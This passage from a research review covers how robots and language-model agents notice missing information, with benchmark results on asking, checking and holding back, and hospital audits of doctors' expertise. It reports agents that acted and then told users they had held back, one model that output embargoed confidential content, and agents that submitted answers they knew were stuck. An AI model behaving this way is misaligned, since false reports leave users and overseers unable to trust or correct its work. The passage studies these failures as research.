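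In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives the example of an agent trained on images of smiling people captioned "happy" and unsmiling people captioned "sad". The face and the caption always match, so the agent has no need to distinguish them. Then the agent gains the ability to change the captions, and images of unsmiling people captioned "happy" appear. The original reward could have referred to either the face or the caption. Armstrong and his colleagues turned this problem into a benchmark, which tests whether a system that discovers the mismatch can produce several candidates for what its reward meant.

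One way to produce candidate features is to train several classifiers together. Each must fit the labelled images, but training also rewards them for disagreeing on unlabelled ones, so one may come to rely on faces and another on captions. The system can then show a person an unsmiling face captioned "happy" and ask for the right label. One answer decides between two candidates, but deciding among eight may take three or more yes-or-no answers.

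The same approach could have helped with a classifier trained to find collapsed lungs on X-rays. It turned out to be detecting chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. The critical cases are patients with a collapsed lung who do not yet have a drain. One labelled X-ray of such a patient would show whether the classifier was supposed to find collapsed lungs or drains.

If nobody is available to ask, the agent can look for an action that does well under every candidate. In the video game CoinRun, where an agent had learned to head right and ignore the coin, the agent could pick up the coin on its way to the right-hand wall. Such an action does not always exist, for example when a classifier must label a mixed image as either happy or sad.

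The unlabelled data determine which candidate features a system can find. Armstrong describes a task where each labelled image shows two handwritten zeros or two handwritten ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use any of hundreds of curves and strokes. Unlabelled images with a zero above a one let the system distinguish the top digit from the bottom digit, while images that join the left half of one digit to the right half of another let it distinguish other features.

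If the unlabelled images contain no mismatches, the classifiers' outputs will not differ and nothing will trigger a question. The disk agent could search its records, without deleting anything, for volumes labelled "test" that people still write to, but this works only if the records include activity as well as labels.

Extrapolation may not always succeed. In Armstrong's formal model, it is easy to construct cases with so many candidates, and such serious consequences for choosing wrongly, that the problem has no solution. He considers it mainly an experimental question whether human values behave this way. Asking someone may also be harder outside image classification, where a system can show them a picture, because a distinction inside a large model may have no obvious name or example.

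### Corrections that the wrong feature explains

The main objection to learning from corrections is that a robot may be able to explain a correction with features it already has, even when the person meant one it lacks. Bobu and Peng call this "feature confusion". Suppose a person pushes a robot's arm mostly down and slightly to the side to move a cup around a laptop. The robot's representation includes height but nothing about laptops. Because the push changed the height efficiently, the robot is confident in its interpretation, so it learns to stay low and never asks what the person meant.

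The disk agent could make the same mistake. If a human stops it from deleting a live volume that happens to be large, it may conclude that she wants to keep large volumes. It will then go on deleting small live ones.

Bobu and Peng expect this to happen especially with highly expressive representations, because some hypothesis can explain almost any single input. They suggest collecting many varied inputs, since eventually no hypothesis will explain all of them. How many the agent needs depends on how many features it has. Suppose a human allows some deletions and blocks others, and the agent has a set of yes-or-no features that are unrelated to her reasons. If each feature is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others, the chance that at least one matches all her decisions is:

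| Unrelated features | After 3 decisions | After 10 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93% | 2% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 62% |

Adding features can make it harder to notice the next missing one. A robot with three features may soon receive a corrective push that none of them explains, while a large network that works from raw images may be able to fit every correction it has received.

An alternative is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, a review of more than 100 papers, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) identify such disagreement and confidence estimates as the two main ways for a robot to detect a faulty representation. But disagreement cannot distinguish a live volume from a test copy that looks the same, because each network receives the same input for both. Asking when the input is unfamiliar fails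 for the same reason.

### Telling a missing feature from human error

The confidence test can also give false alarms, because a clumsy push changes the robot's features inefficiently, just as a push about an unknown laptop does. Lourenço and colleagues describe setting the threshold with data from controlled trials, which show how confidence is distributed when the known features explain a correction and when they don't. The robot can then apply Bayes' rule to these distributions.

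Suppose 10 percent of corrections concern a missing feature. These produce low confidence 80 percent of the time, while other corrections do so 20 percent of the time because people are clumsy. After one push with low confidence, the probability that a feature is missing is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31 percent

If the person pushes again at the same place for the same reason, and the confidence is low again, the probability rises to 64 percent. After a third such push it is 88 percent.

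The robot's threshold for asking depends on the harm from each mistake, as with the medical thresholds. If an unnecessary lesson loses 10 and failing to learn a missing feature loses 50, the robot should ask when the probability of a missing feature is above 10/60, or about 17 percent, so one push is enough reason to ask. If both mistakes lose 50, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and the robot should wait for the second push.

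This calculation assumes that clumsy pushes are independent, but some people are clumsy every time. Several of the novices who taught features with a mouse knew what they wanted to show but found it hard to show with that interface. Repeated low confidence may then reflect the interface instead of a missing feature. The direction of the pushes might help tell the two apart, since pushes about a laptop should all lead away from it. Bobu and Peng say that collecting more data takes a lot of effort and works badly when a robot has to decide during a task, after only a few observations. They recommend better models of how people make mistakes.

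A robot can also be too quick to blame the person. If it is certain that its features are complete, as the disk agent is certain that there is no live data, it will attribute every correction it can't explain to human error.

The test also doesn't help if nobody intervenes. When an object has moved and nobody corrects the robot, Lourenço and colleagues' system treats the move as irrelevant to its features. This is reasonable if the person is watching and can see the problem. But a human who sees only the label "test" will not block the deletion of a live volume, and the disk agent would wrongly infer from her silence that it needs no other feature.

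Poor exploration or a poor representation can also restrict the evidence an agent has for adapting later, as Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*. For instance, if the disk agent leaves every volume labelled "test" alone, nobody will have a deletion to correct. Meinert and colleagues propose ten goals for agents that keep learning after deployment, and they know of no published evaluation in which a single agent achieves all ten. One of these goals is active sensing, in which the agent adapts what information it acquires as its own goals and uncertainty change.

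People may find the gap themselves if they can inspect the representation. In their 2024 review, Bobu and colleagues recommend tools that let people examine and correct a robot's representation before deployment, because a robot's behaviour rarely shows why it fails. An administrator who learned that the disk agent decides by the label alone could recognize the danger before the agent deleted anything, if she knew that live volumes sometimes carry that label.

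## Experiments on whether language-model agents ask, check or stop

A language-model agent can ask a question, open another file or refuse to continue, but it first has to notice that something is missing. Researchers test whether it does by removing a fact from a task or adding a contradiction, then recording what the agent does.

### Asking when the answer is worth the interruption

Dong and colleagues built an agent that applies the value-of-information formula before every question. It starts with a list of things the user might want, a list of possible actions and some candidate questions. A language model supplies the probabilities:

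1. It estimates how likely each item on the list is to be what the user wants.
2. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is. All the questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so there are few answers to consider.
3. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation and estimates the user's wishes again.

The agent uses these estimates to calculate the value of information for each question, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

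A common alternative is a confidence threshold, where the agent keeps asking until the model reports being, say, 90 percent sure. Suppose asking a question lowers the agent's reward by 0.05 but makes a correct answer 3 percentage points more likely. The expected gain is 0.03 if a correct answer earns 1 and 0.3 if it earns 10, so asking is worthwhile only in the second case. A confidence threshold leads to the same decision in both cases because it doesn't account for the stakes.

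The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which flight a user would prefer, and shopping from a vague request. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they tuned only the alternatives. The table gives Gemini's scores on the animal and disease tasks combined.

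| Cost of a question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 (confidence threshold) | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 (confidence threshold) | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 (always five questions) | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 (confidence threshold) | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (no questions) | −0.96 |

When the penalty for asking a question was highest, the agent would have done better never to ask. This is possibly because an agent that picks the highest of several rough estimates tends to pick an overestimate, which does more harm when the penalty is large. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals.

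The method looks only one question ahead, so an agent using it can also ask too few questions. With 100 equally likely animals, a question that rules out half of them raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 to 2 percent. If a correct guess scores 1 point, the question adds 0.01 points to the expected score. If each question deducts 0.05 points, an agent with accurate probabilities would not ask it, although seven such questions would identify the animal for a total deduction of 0.35 points.

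### Coding tasks with missing information

Dong and colleagues' agent chooses from prewritten questions. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents find the gaps in a task themselves. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half of them repairs to large software projects and half database queries. Of these gaps, 42 percent are missing facts, 36 percent ambiguous requests and 22 percent contradictions. One query asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

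The agent can call a tool that simulates a knowledgeable colleague. The tool uses another language model to compare the agent's question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing fact. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question". The researchers kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without these answers.

The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first when it had all the facts and then when it had to ask for them.

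| Model | Database: all facts | Database: must ask | Gaps resolved | Software: all facts | Software: must ask | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

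The drop in success is larger than the share of missed gaps because an agent must resolve every gap to solve a task. For example, an agent that independently resolves each of four gaps with probability 0.6 resolves all four in 13 percent of attempts.

Most gaps became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent of the gaps when it had access to the database, but 11 percent when it had just the written request and the asking tool. An agent that asks all its questions before it starts would therefore miss most of the gaps.

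Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran the same benchmark with newer models inside commercial coding tools. With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7 percent of the tasks, and Claude Code running Opus 4.7 solved 3 percent. Adding the asking tool and detailed instructions on when to ask raised these figures to 53 and 15 percent. Codex responded strongly to a warning that it would fail if it did not ask. Claude Code improved when the instructions no longer let it infer answers from the existing code. Much of Codex's original failure thus came from not asking rather than from being unable to use the answers. But a strong instruction to ask suits a benchmark in which every task has at least three gaps, and it might annoy users whose requests are complete.

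A benchmark that scores only the final result can count a correct guess as a success. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate websites, includes requests that could refer to more than one item. The paper reviews 78 runs in which the agent chose the right item. In 69 of them, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose. The agent had received an answer from the user in three runs and had found enough evidence itself in another three.

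### Failing to notice a gap and failing to act on it

*ACCORD* (2026) distinguishes agents that never look for a fact they need from agents that have the fact but don't use it. In a typical case of the first failure, an agent finds a relevant document but doesn't open it, and instead writes code for the format it expects.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers placed the complete solution to a task where the agent could find it. One agent listed an app called "solution" among those available and moved on without checking what it did. An agent might have a good reason not to use a solution it finds, since that could count as cheating, but this would not explain the failure to investigate. Agents were able to use the solutions when told to. On a set of command-line tasks, success rose from 55.9 percent at baseline to 81.7 percent when the instructions told agents to run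 the solution file.

An agent can also recognize a problem and carry on. Elfeki and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 records of failed runs. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing, and giving them a way to ask barely changed this. In 45 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's failures to do what the database task required, the model recognized in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. It had no way to ask in those runs, but giving it a tool for asking lowered the share by only 5 percentage points.

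*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) similarly finds that when agents search for evidence, judging a source's results useless rarely leads them to stop querying it. Better detection of useless results would not be enough to fix this, because the agents' judgments also have to affect what they do next.

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied when agents hold back, either by refusing or asking for clarification. They created 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and hold back from the other, which differs in a single detail. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The table averages the results over 17 models.

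| Reason to hold back | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's tools cannot do the task | 67% |
| An essential tool fails | 56% |
| A risk emerges during the task | 55% |
| The request lacks a detail | 51% |
| The request is ambiguous | 39% |
| The stakes are high | 36% |
| The request contradicts itself | 33% |
| The agent finds conflicting evidence | 28% |

The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, each handled about 59 percent of the pairs correctly. On average, models completed 81 percent of the tasks they should carry out but held back from only 59 percent of the tasks they should not. They were no better at holding back when a task would change something, such as by deleting a file, than when it only required a report.

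Some reasons to hold back, such as two records that disagree, appear only during the work. In 74 percent of the failures on these tasks, a tool had already returned the warning sign before the agent went ahead. More searching would not have helped, although the figure does not show how often the model noticed the sign. GPT-5.4 clearly noticed it in one case, because it repeated the label "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content.

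Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 115 runs, or 2.6 percent of those in which the agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user that it had held back. A user who read only the final message would not know there was anything to fix.

### Judging an action and carrying it out

A model may say it would ask and then fail to do so while working. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this with 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the agent proposes moving one to the trash. In a matching scenario, it proposes deleting the file permanently. The agent knows which file it is dealing with in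 both cases, so any question would be about permission.

Ten models judged the proposed actions, then received 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, including a way to ask the user. Every model stopped to ask less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5 percent of its judgments but only 4.2 percent of its tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rates were 40.0 and 6.7 percent.

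Pochampally could not identify the cause because the acting test differed from the judging test in several ways. When acting, models had to come up with the action on their own and answer in a different format, and the prompt didn't mention permission. The list of choices in the judging test may have reminded models that they could ask. Whatever the cause, a developer who only asks a model to judge proposed actions may overestimate how often it will consult its user.

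The scenarios also include 48 matched pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether the action is reversible. These pairs test for a form of aliasing, because a model that ignores the feature will respond to both scenarios in the same way. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that chose a response by looking for certain words. It agreed with three human annotators on 69 percent of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, but it changed its decision in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The models' responses changed in the expected direction in 46 to 71 percent of the pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the annotators most often, but it acted equally often in both scenarios of every pair that varied the stakes.

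These results depend on a small set of situations. More than half of the pairs of situations meant to differ only in stakes or reversibility also differed in something else, such as whether the task could succeed. The annotators were computer-science students who often disagreed. Rewording the request for a decision without changing its meaning changed how often one model chose to act by as much as 52.5 percentage points.

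The three models tested did much better when a written policy determined the right decision, reaching 97 to 100 percent accuracy. This supports Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's approach of making a pause depend on what an operation requires. But the rule must not rely on a distinction the agent cannot make. A rule against deleting live data would not stop the disk agent, which treats the volume as a test copy.

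### How quickly an answer loses its value

In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent can usefully work while it waits for an answer because the work does not depend on the missing fact. When it does depend on that fact, a late answer may mean starting again. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe the limit this sets as

value at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

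where *C*(*t*) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. If 80 percent of an agent's work assumed the wrong goal, at most a fifth of the answer's original value remains.

The researchers measured the decline with 84 incomplete tasks, four models and more than 6,000 runs. Rather than letting the agents ask questions, they inserted the missing information at a set point, defined relative to the usual length of a run with complete instructions. The information could concern the goal, an input (such as which data to use), a constraint (such as a spending limit) or the context (background knowledge). The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

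| Missing information | Given at the start | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use: input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Tool use: constraint | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Tool use: context | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Code repair: goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
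| Code repair: input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Code repair: constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| Code repair: context | 67% | 92% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 75% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10 percent of a run, while an answer about an input stays useful until about halfway. The tool-use results support this only in part, because both kinds of answer lost about three quarters of their value between the 10 and 30 percent marks. An answer about the goal raised the success rate by 38 percentage points when given after 10 percent of the run and by 10 points when given after 30 percent. For an answer about an input, the gains were 13 and 3 points.

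In code repair, an answer about the goal raised success from 46 to 71 percent even when it arrived after 90 percent of the run. The results for constraints in tool use are uninformative because complete instructions did not help there either. The results for context come from only 5 combinations of task and model in tool use and 12 in code repair. These small numbers may explain why agents with complete instructions did worse in code repair than agents that never got the missing context. On a third benchmark, which simulates office work, agents failed so often that the timing of answers made little visible difference. Overall, the results support asking early but do not establish a deadline for each kind of question.

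In a separate test, three models each ran 100 sessions of incomplete office tasks and could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude succeeded in 11 percent of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3 percent, so asking more often did not go with better results, though the models differ in many other ways.

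### Looking something up or asking the user

An agent that has noticed a gap in its information must also decide where to find the answer. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. In one example, a traveller asks for a later flight. Only the traveller knows what "later" means, but the agent can look up the ticket number. One agent asked the traveller for the ticket number. Another looked everything up instead of asking what "later" meant, and booked the wrong flight.

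Their method samples several interpretations of the request and estimates the probabilities of the next action under each. It then splits the total uncertainty into two parts:

H(average) = [H(average) − average of H] + average of H

H(average) is the entropy of the action probabilities after averaging them over the interpretations, and "average of H" is the mean entropy within an interpretation. The part in brackets measures how much the interpretations disagree. If the disagreement is high, the agent asks the user. If it is low but much uncertainty remains within each interpretation, the agent checks the records. If both are low, the agent acts.

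Suppose "later" has two equally likely readings, and the agent is certain that one means an evening flight and the other a flight the next day. The disagreement between the readings is 1 bit and the remaining uncertainty is zero, so the agent should ask. If both readings leave the agent split evenly between the same two flights, the disagreement is zero and the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit, so it should check.

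The researchers compared this method with agents that could only ask, could only check, or chose between the two when prompted. All used Qwen3-8B, a small model.

| Method | Shop tasks solved | Airline tasks solved | Questions per task | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added questions or checks | 16.8% | 18.0% | – | – |
| Only asks | 24.3% | 26.0% | 2.0 | – |
| Only checks | 15.7% | 30.0% | – | 8.5 |
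| Model chooses when prompted | 23.5% | 28.0% | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Chooses by type of uncertainty | 27.0% | 29.3% | 2.2 | 4.8 |

Checking alone did not improve results on the shop tasks, while the agent that chose by type of uncertainty did comparatively well on both sets. The differences are small in absolute terms because there were only 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, and every version failed at least 70 percent of them.

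Li and colleagues also classified about 19,000 steps from the benchmark and found that 89 percent of the information needs concerned facts in the system and 11 percent concerned the user's wishes. Their agent sent about 31 percent of its queries to the user. This does not prove that it asked the user too often, because it also looked things up with ordinary tool calls, which Li and colleagues count as acting rather than querying.

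*iPrefBench* (2026) tests more directly whether agents' questions are necessary. It gives phone-operating agents incomplete requests and a history of the user's behaviour. The agents can infer some of the missing details from the history, but only the user knows the others. Between 60 and 77 percent of the agents' questions were necessary. Adding a separate step for questions made agents ask more and complete more tasks, but a smaller share of their questions was necessary.

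Li and colleagues' method would not help the disk agent, which has no doubt of either kind.

### Training agents to ask useful questions

Training can reward a question for what its answer reveals. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to suggest questions to an agent doing the same kind of customer service. The reward is

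*R* = (1/*L*) · [log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*)]

where *G* is a text describing what the user really wants, *L* is its length in tokens, *x* is the conversation so far, and *Q* and *A* are the question and answer. A question earns a reward if the answer makes the true goal more likely in the model's estimate. Not asking earns zero, and a distracting exchange can earn less than zero. De Sabbata and colleagues rewarded reasoning in a similar way.

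During training, a simulated user answered the model's questions. The researchers had this user reveal details only when a question was specific and relevant, because the model would learn to ask vague questions if they were enough to get the whole goal.

Before training, the model asked 4.2 questions per task and the agent solved 14.9 percent of tasks, compared with 15.4 percent without questions. After training, the model asked 1.3 questions and the agent solved 17.8 percent. That is about two more of the 115 shop tasks and one or two more of the 50 airline tasks than the agent solved without questions. There was little more to gain, because the agent solved only 18 percent even when it was told at the start everything the user wanted. Across five agents, the trained model raised average success from 23.6 to 27.3 percent. Rewarding questions that another language model rated as good lowered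 average success to 13.2 percent.

*CLAIM* (2026) selects questions for training without using the true goal. It generates several answers to a request, groups those with the same meaning, and picks the question that most reduces the entropy over the groups. This score doesn't reward a question for correcting something the model is wrongly certain about. Deng and colleagues' reward does, but after training, their model has to recognize such cases without knowing the goal.

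Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for finding gaps planted in its tasks. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Success rose from 11 to 24 percent on held-out database tasks and from 1 to 7 percent on held-out software tasks. Training on one kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other, which suggests that it learned something more general than where one kind of task tends to have gaps. There were only 30 held-out tasks of each kind, so the model succeeded on about four more database tasks and two more software tasks than before.

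### Planted gaps, simulated users and older models

Because experimenters plant the gaps themselves, they can measure whether an agent notices them, but the tests cover only kinds of gap that people have already thought of. Liu and colleagues generated their tasks with language models, and human reviewers rated 94 to 98 percent of a sample as well designed. GPT-5.4 judged every model's responses, including its own.

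Gaps may also be more common in benchmarks, where they are planted, than in real work. Suppose an agent asks in 60 percent of tasks that have a gap and 10 percent of those that do not. If half of all tasks have a gap, then 86 percent of the tasks in which the agent asks have a gap. If only 5 percent of all tasks have one, the figure falls to 24 percent, even though the agent behaves the same way. Researchers can therefore use a benchmark to compare agents on the same tasks, but not to predict how often an agent will interrupt a company's staff unnecessarily. Records of deployed agents are better evidence for that.

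The simulated users in these experiments usually know the answer and reply at once. The experiments can therefore show that an agent asked a relevant question, but not whether asking is wise when the human knows no more than the agent.

Developers have since replaced many of the models tested, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. Comparisons between generations are more informative. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude models correctly held back more often than older ones by 13 percentage points, and newer Gemini models by 22. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more of the tasks they should carry out, but became worse at holding back from tasks they should not.

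## Records from emergency rooms and coding agents

Unlike benchmarks that leave out information on purpose, records of real work have no answer key, but they include real outcomes and involve people who know things the machine doesn't. For example, researchers can use hospital records to test whether doctors can tell apart patients that a model can't.

### Doctors and patients with identical scores

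An emergency room doctor has to decide whether to admit a patient with acute gastrointestinal bleeding or send them home. The definitive tests are invasive and expensive, so guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score. It runs from 0 to 23 and depends on nine characteristics, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and liver disease. According to the guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

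Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied 3,617 such patients at three hospitals. They counted admission as the right decision if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days. About 42 percent met at least one of these criteria. The table compares the doctors' decisions with simple rules based on the score.

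| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Decisions that were right | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Doctors can be less accurate than a score overall and still know something it leaves out. A hospital that replaced the doctors' decisions with the score could lose that knowledge, even though these averages suggest it would lose little.

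To test for this, the researchers paired patients with identical values for all nine inputs and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors had used only those inputs, a swap would be as likely to improve the decisions as to worsen them. Most swaps made no difference, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. Among 1,000 pairs, swapping made the decisions worse in 42 and better in 2. Chance alone would produce such a lopsided split less than once in ten billion times.

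### Groups that no model in a class can split

The swapping test shows that the doctors added information on average, but not for which patients. In a sample of 2,893 patients, there were 669 different combinations of the nine inputs, and most of them covered only a handful of people. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, therefore define larger groups. A group *S* is *α*-indistinguishable for a class of models if every model *f* in the class satisfies

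|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ *α*

Here *X* is the patient's recorded data and *Y* is the outcome. The covariance measures how closely predictions and outcomes rise and fall together within the group. When *α* is near zero, the patients' records may differ, but the differences barely help any model in the class predict the outcome. The group contains aliased cases if some of its patients need admission and others do not.

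The groups depend on the class of models. If the class contains only the Glasgow-Blatchford score, patients with the same score form a group. Finding that doctors still add something is a stronger result when the class is richer. The researchers chose all decision trees with at most three successive splits on the nine inputs and the score. An algorithm built a risk estimate, corrected it wherever such a tree could still improve it substantially, and then sorted patients into seven groups by estimated risk.

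The researchers then checked whether the doctors' decisions still correlated with outcomes within each group, using 724 patients they had held back. Overall they did, and the decisions added the most information in one group. The doctors had admitted everyone in the highest-risk group, so their decisions there could not distinguish between patients.

Such a correlation guarantees better predictions. Using the doctor's decision *Ŷ* to predict the outcome *Y* within a group lowers the mean squared error by at least 4 · Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2*α* compared with any model in the class. Suppose half of a group needs admission, and a doctor admits half and is right for 80 percent of the patients admitted and 80 percent of those sent home. Without the doctor's decision, the best estimate is a 50 percent risk for everyone, with an error of 0.25. With it, the estimate is 80 percent for admitted patients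 and 20 percent for the rest, and the error falls to 0.16. The covariance is 0.15, and 4 × 0.15² is 0.09, which matches the improvement.

The real improvement was much smaller. Across all 724 patients, adding the doctors' decisions lowered the error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Deferring in some groups and not in others

If a model cannot distinguish between the patients in a group, it makes sense to use one rule for the whole group: admit everyone, send everyone home, or let the doctor decide. With seven groups, there are 2,187 ways to combine these rules. The table compares two of these combinations with leaving every decision to the doctor.

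| Policy | Decisions automated | Admitted, of those who needed it | Admitted, of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor decides for every group | 0% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Admit the whole highest-risk group; doctor decides for the others | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Doctor decides for one group only | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

Automating the highest-risk group changes no decisions, since the doctors admitted all those patients anyway. Deferring there uses their time for nothing.

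Per 1,000 patients, the last policy avoids about 136 needless admissions but sends home about 10 more people who needed a bed. It is therefore better only if one missed patient is less than about 14 times as bad as one needless admission. Alur and colleagues warn that it may be unsuitable for real use, because guidelines call for a rule to catch at least 99 percent of those who need admission. The researchers also used the same 724 patients to pick out promising policies and to measure them, so some of the results may be partly luck.

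### What the doctors may have known

None of these results shows what information the doctors used. They may have asked whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The Glasgow-Blatchford score does not include these drugs, and a patient's electronic record may not list them.

The doctors may also have used data the hospital already had. The score converts haemoglobin to a six-point scale, so two patients with the same score inputs can have different haemoglobin readings, and a doctor may have looked at the exact number. The 2023 study found similar results with other definitions of the inputs, but it did not trace the doctors' advantage to any particular fact.

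An expert can do better than a class of models even when both have exactly the same data. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) compared three radiologists with eight algorithms on 500 chest X-rays. All eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung in 148 of them. From the images alone, the radiologists correctly cleared 19 to 48 percent of the patients in this group without a collapsed lung, but missed 7 to 27 percent of those with one.

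The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the doctors were asking about blood thinners, a system could ask for that fact and still make the decision itself, as in learning to ask. If they were reading exact haemoglobin values, the model needs more precise data that the hospital already holds. If they were using judgment that nobody can reproduce, the system should keep deferring.

The doctors' decisions may also have affected the outcomes. An admitted patient who receives urgent treatment counts as having needed admission. If the doctor had sent the same patient home, the patient would count only after dying or coming back. The researchers reply that they could see readmissions and that a separate specialist usually decides on the treatment. This reduces the problem but may not remove it.

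### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Developers of coding agents have far larger records, but with less information about outcomes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the programming interface through which customers run their own agents. Anthropic analyzed questions and interruptions in 500,000 Claude Code sessions. For the interface, it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending an email, because it could not link the calls into sessions.

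Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching the agent and interrupting it.

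Anthropic also sorted the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for the agent's stops in 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
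| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in eight of the agent's stops was to clarify the request. More often, the agent stopped to get a decision about approach, a test result or access. In the largest group of interruptions, the user had to supply context or a correction without being asked, which is evidence of gaps that the agent missed or did not act on.

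Anthropic takes the higher rate of questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as a planning mode may also affect how often it stops. The rate could double from simple to complex tasks even if the agent is worse at noticing missing information in complex ones. Suppose an important fact is missing from 5 percent of simple tasks and 20 percent of complex ones. If the agent asks about the missing fact in 40 percent of those simple tasks and 20 percent of those complex ones, it asks in 2 percent of all simple tasks and 4 percent of all complex tasks.

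Claude also labelled how complex each task was and why each turn ended. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying data by hand. A model that misses an ambiguity while working may miss it again when labelling the session.

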